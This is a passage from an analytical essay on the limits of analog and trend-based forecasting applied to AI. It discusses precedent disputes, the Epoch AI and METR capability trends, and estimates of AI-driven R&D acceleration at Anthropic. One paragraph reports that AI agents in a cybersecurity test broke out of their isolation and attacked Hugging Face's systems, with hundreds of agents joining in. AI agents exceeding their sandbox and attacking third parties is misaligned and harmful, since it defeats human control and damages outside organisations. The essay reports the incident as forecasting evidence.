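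If nobody knows what has changed, the forecaster has to wait for forecast errors to reveal it. Suppose past errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the change shifts every outcome by 0.5. The average of 16 independent errors has a standard error of 0.25, so it takes about 16 outcomes before the shift equals two standard errors. If weather patterns two days apart are independent, a weather forecaster has 16 outcomes after about a month. The United States had eight recessions between 1959 and 2009, so at that rate a recession forecaster would wait about a century.

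## What the conditions imply for forecasting AI developments

People who forecast AI often start by comparing it to an earlier technology. Those who expect decades of gradual change tend to choose electricity, and those who expect a dangerous race between governments choose nuclear weapons. Each comparison is an analog forecast, with past technologies as the library and AI today as the target state, so it has to meet the same conditions as a weather analog.

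### Fifty technologies

Suppose historians agree on a list of 50 important technologies and describe each by a few independent features, such as how fast its cost fell or how many industries used it. The distance formula of Platzer and colleagues then gives the average distance from AI to its nearest precedent, again as a share of the radius that includes every case.

| Independent features | Nearest precedent | Fifth-nearest | Technologies needed to bring the nearest to 0.1 |
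|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 79 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 65,000 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 6 billion |

With two features, the list of 50 technologies probably contains a fairly close precedent, but with ten, the closest one is 0.64 of the way to the edge of the library. Doubling the list to 100 technologies would only reduce that distance to 0.60.

These figures are illustrative, and they are optimistic because the formula assumes 50 independent cases from one unchanged system. Refrigerators, washing machines and electric lights all spread with the electricity supply, so they are not independent cases. If the 50 technologies belong to ten families whose members succeed or fail together, there are only about ten independent cases, and the distance to the nearest precedent on five features rises from 0.42 to 0.58. The system has also changed, since a printer in 1500 and a software company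 in 2000 worked under very different laws, markets and means of communication.

An analyst can get a closer match by using fewer features, but may then leave out one that decides the outcome. AI's role in building its own successors could be such a feature. No earlier technology did much of the research for its own successors, although machine tools make better machine tools and computers help engineers design computers. Past cases therefore can't be used to estimate this feature's effect, just as they couldn't for the shop closures of 2020.

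### No agreed state and no agreed distance

Meteorologists know from the equations of the atmosphere that they need air pressure to describe the weather, but nobody has equations for determining which variables are needed to describe a technology. Hosni and Vulpiani point out that even physicists often don't know how many variables they need to describe a system completely.

Nor is there an agreed distance. Take three features with invented scores from 0 to 10.

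| | Breadth of use | Speed of spread | Capacity for sudden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Electricity | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 4 | 10 |

With equal weights, electricity is the closer precedent, at a distance of 7.1 against 9.4 for nuclear weapons. With a weight of 4 on capacity for harm, nuclear weapons are closer, at 10.8 against 11.2. An economist could defend equal weights, and a general could defend the extra weight on harm. Weather forecasters can settle such a dispute by testing both sets of weights on thousands of past forecasts, but 50 technologies are too few for that. A similarity-weighted average over all 50 would avoid picking a single precedent, but someone would still have to choose how much weight to give each feature when measuring similarity.

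### The dispute over precedents

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to ordinary technologies such as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, as those did. They support the comparison with a mechanism as well as a resemblance. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rearranged whole factories around many small motors.

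Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. This argument requires AI to resemble electricity in only one broad respect, so it is a much safer use of precedent than a claim that the two technologies are alike in general. But it is mainly a forecast of economic effects, so AI systems could improve very quickly on tests without refuting it. It would be stronger evidence against the argument if AI systems began to reorganize institutions themselves.

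The economist Robin Hanson uses whole economic eras as his past cases. He divides human history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own roughly steady rate of growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the first era, every 900 years in the second and every 15 years in the third, so growth sped up about 280-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. A third transition on the same scale would make the economy double every three weeks to three months, and Hanson thinks machine intelligence could cause one.

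Hanson's comparison shows that growth can change abruptly, which makes it a useful corrective to the assumption that growth must continue at the industrial rate. But it includes only two past transitions, which are almost no help in estimating how large the next change would be. If we treat the logarithms of the two speed-up factors as draws from a normal distribution, the standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next factor extends about 20-million-fold on either side of the central estimate, and easily includes no speed-up at all.

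Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has debated Hanson at length, objects to this way of arguing. He accepts the outside view for problems such as predicting when students will finish their essays, because a new essay resembles earlier ones about as much as they resemble each other. But when a new case has a different causal structure from earlier ones, he argues, each side can pick the reference class that suits it and declare the discussion over.

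Yudkowsky's condition is similar to the distance check for weather states, and AI could well fail it. But a forecaster who rejects every precedent has to forecast from a causal theory of AI, and such theories don't have a long record of forecasts to show how accurate they are.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, recommends in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people stop using the term because they apply it to reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and even suspicion of anything that sounds strange. Evidence that one of these works isn't evidence that the others do, so forecasters should say which method they are using.

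His advice matters here because extrapolating AI's own trend is different from matching AI to another technology. Extending a line through AI test scores doesn't involve comparing AI to electricity or farming. The trend may continue even if all the analogies are bad, but only as long as its causes persist.

### Does AI progress behave like the tides?

Aggregate measures of AI, like tide levels, may depend on only a few effective variables. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the highest score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year.

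Epoch AI's figures allow a simple test of extrapolation. A line fitted to the seven record-setting models from September 2024 to October 2025 predicts a score of 160.1 for 9 June 2026, eight months later. The actual record on that day was 162.5. Persistence would have predicted 150.3, the October record, and no average of past scores could have been higher. The test slightly favors extrapolation because it uses scores from a September 2026 version of the index, which differ slightly from those a forecaster would have had in October 2025.

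The same data include a case where extrapolation failed badly. Epoch AI fits a separate line to models without this kind of reasoning, and it rises by only 6 points a year. In December 2024 the upper end of the 90 percent prediction interval around that line was about 139, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7. Extending the line to June 2026 would have given a forecast of about 144, almost 19 points too low.

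Unlike the tide, which returns to the same levels every day, the AI record only rises, so each new record lies outside the library of past cases. Forecasters therefore have to assume that the trend will continue at the same slope, as they do when a river gauge reads higher than ever before. They can estimate that slope from 13 record-setting reasoning models, and they have one clear example of the slope changing.

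METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure, a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, and that newer models suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months.

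If a forecaster extends both rates for two years from an eight-hour horizon, the horizon grows to about 86 hours, or two working weeks, at the slower rate and about 930 hours, almost half a working year, at the faster one.

Some evidence suggests that the horizon reflects a broad trend rather than the quirks of one test. According to METR's *Featured Research*, horizons grew at rates generally similar to the original seven-month doubling across nine benchmarks, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving. But METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours. The measured trend can therefore break because the tasks have become too easy, even if the systems keep improving as before.

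Researchers also lack a common unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses *effective compute*, roughly how much more computing power an older model's algorithms would have needed to match a newer model. Doubling effective compute does not necessarily double the time horizon, and neither measure converts to index points at a fixed rate. Two people looking at the same models can therefore mean different things by "twice as fast".

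None of these measures would have predicted a particular event such as the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the company's systems. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had joined the attack. A rising index made it more plausible that agents could do this, but did not indicate when they would attack or which company.

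Forecasters could instead estimate how often such breaches will happen, but a single breach in a year would leave the rate very uncertain. If breaches are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from one in 40 years to more than five a year. The count also depends on which incidents an analyst considers similar enough to include, so the problem of distance remains.

### Has the pace of progress already changed?

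AI researchers have a particular reason to suspect that trends in their field will change, because AI now does part of the research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set itself: the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

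METR examined this claim, with access to internal data, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

A longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out the same day in November. Its central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

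Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. On that measure, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analysis methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

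Epoch AI's public scores suggest one reason Anthropic's figure is higher than the figure for all developers. The table compares growth in the best available score, in points per year.

| Period | Best Anthropic model | Best model from any developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.7 | 1.2 |

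Anthropic was three points behind the leader in September 2025 and held the record by June 2026, so part of its acceleration was catching up. The comparison is rough because it uses only three dates. Anthropic had released nothing with a higher score by 24 July, and using that as the last date lowers its ratio from 1.7 to 1.5. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the acceleration is much clearer with Anthropic's internal models included, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

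Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling is a return to normal. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI warned, in its earlier study of the speed-up from reasoning models, that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks where correctness is hard to verify.

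It is even less certain how much of the acceleration comes from AI itself. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and they guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the rate has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

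*My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's report, gave a much lower estimate. It estimated that engineering work was 1.6 times faster but that AI progress as a whole was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineers are only some of the people involved and faster work doesn't supply more computing power for experiments. For the same reasons, employees' impressions are a poor guide. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

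METR's estimate deserves more weight than the lower one because its researchers saw data on unreleased models. The estimate is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, weaker evidence that it has sped up twofold, and weaker still for the industry.

Outsiders would take months to notice a doubling in the growth of Epoch AI's index. If growth had doubled on 9 June 2026, the last date used to fit the index's trend, the index would have reached about 174 by mid-November, just at the top of the 90 percent prediction interval for that date. Until then, the scores would have been consistent with no change in growth.

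The library of past cases has no precedent for what happens after such an acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build ever better successors, less than a year away. METR's researchers saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that Claude could match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remained far behind them in choosing goals. A trend measured on well-specified tasks gives little information about how fast that gap will close.

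### Few forecasts to score

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to predict AI progress. By 2025 it could score four of the questions, all about AI performance on tests. On average, the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to the results that occurred, and the experts 24.6 percent. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the superforecasters had given 2.3 percent and the experts 8.6 percent.

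On the Olympiad question, the squared error was about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

These results are evidence against the judgment of people who expected AI to keep progressing at its earlier pace, but they can't be attributed to a particular forecasting method, because participants could reason however they liked. They also amount to fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. Reasoning models arrived between the forecasts and the outcomes and raised scores on several tests at once, so one surprise could have made several forecasts wrong. Because the questions were about test performance, the results don't show that forecasters also underestimate how fast businesses will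 adopt AI, a process Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

A weather forecaster can test a method on hundreds of separate days, but someone forecasting AI must first judge whether two developments are instances of the same thing. Hosni and Vulpiani recount the statistician Bruno de Finetti's view that treating events as repeatable is an assumption, which a forecaster should state openly. That assumption is fairly safe for the next monthly reading of an index, but less so for the first time AI takes over most of AI research, because there will be only one trial.

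AI developers also read these forecasts and may change their plans in response. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one. The writer doubts that the delay is important and notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. Epoch AI's index could not show whether the delay mattered, because six weeks of progress at the usual rate is about 1.6 points and the prediction interval is nearly ten points wide.
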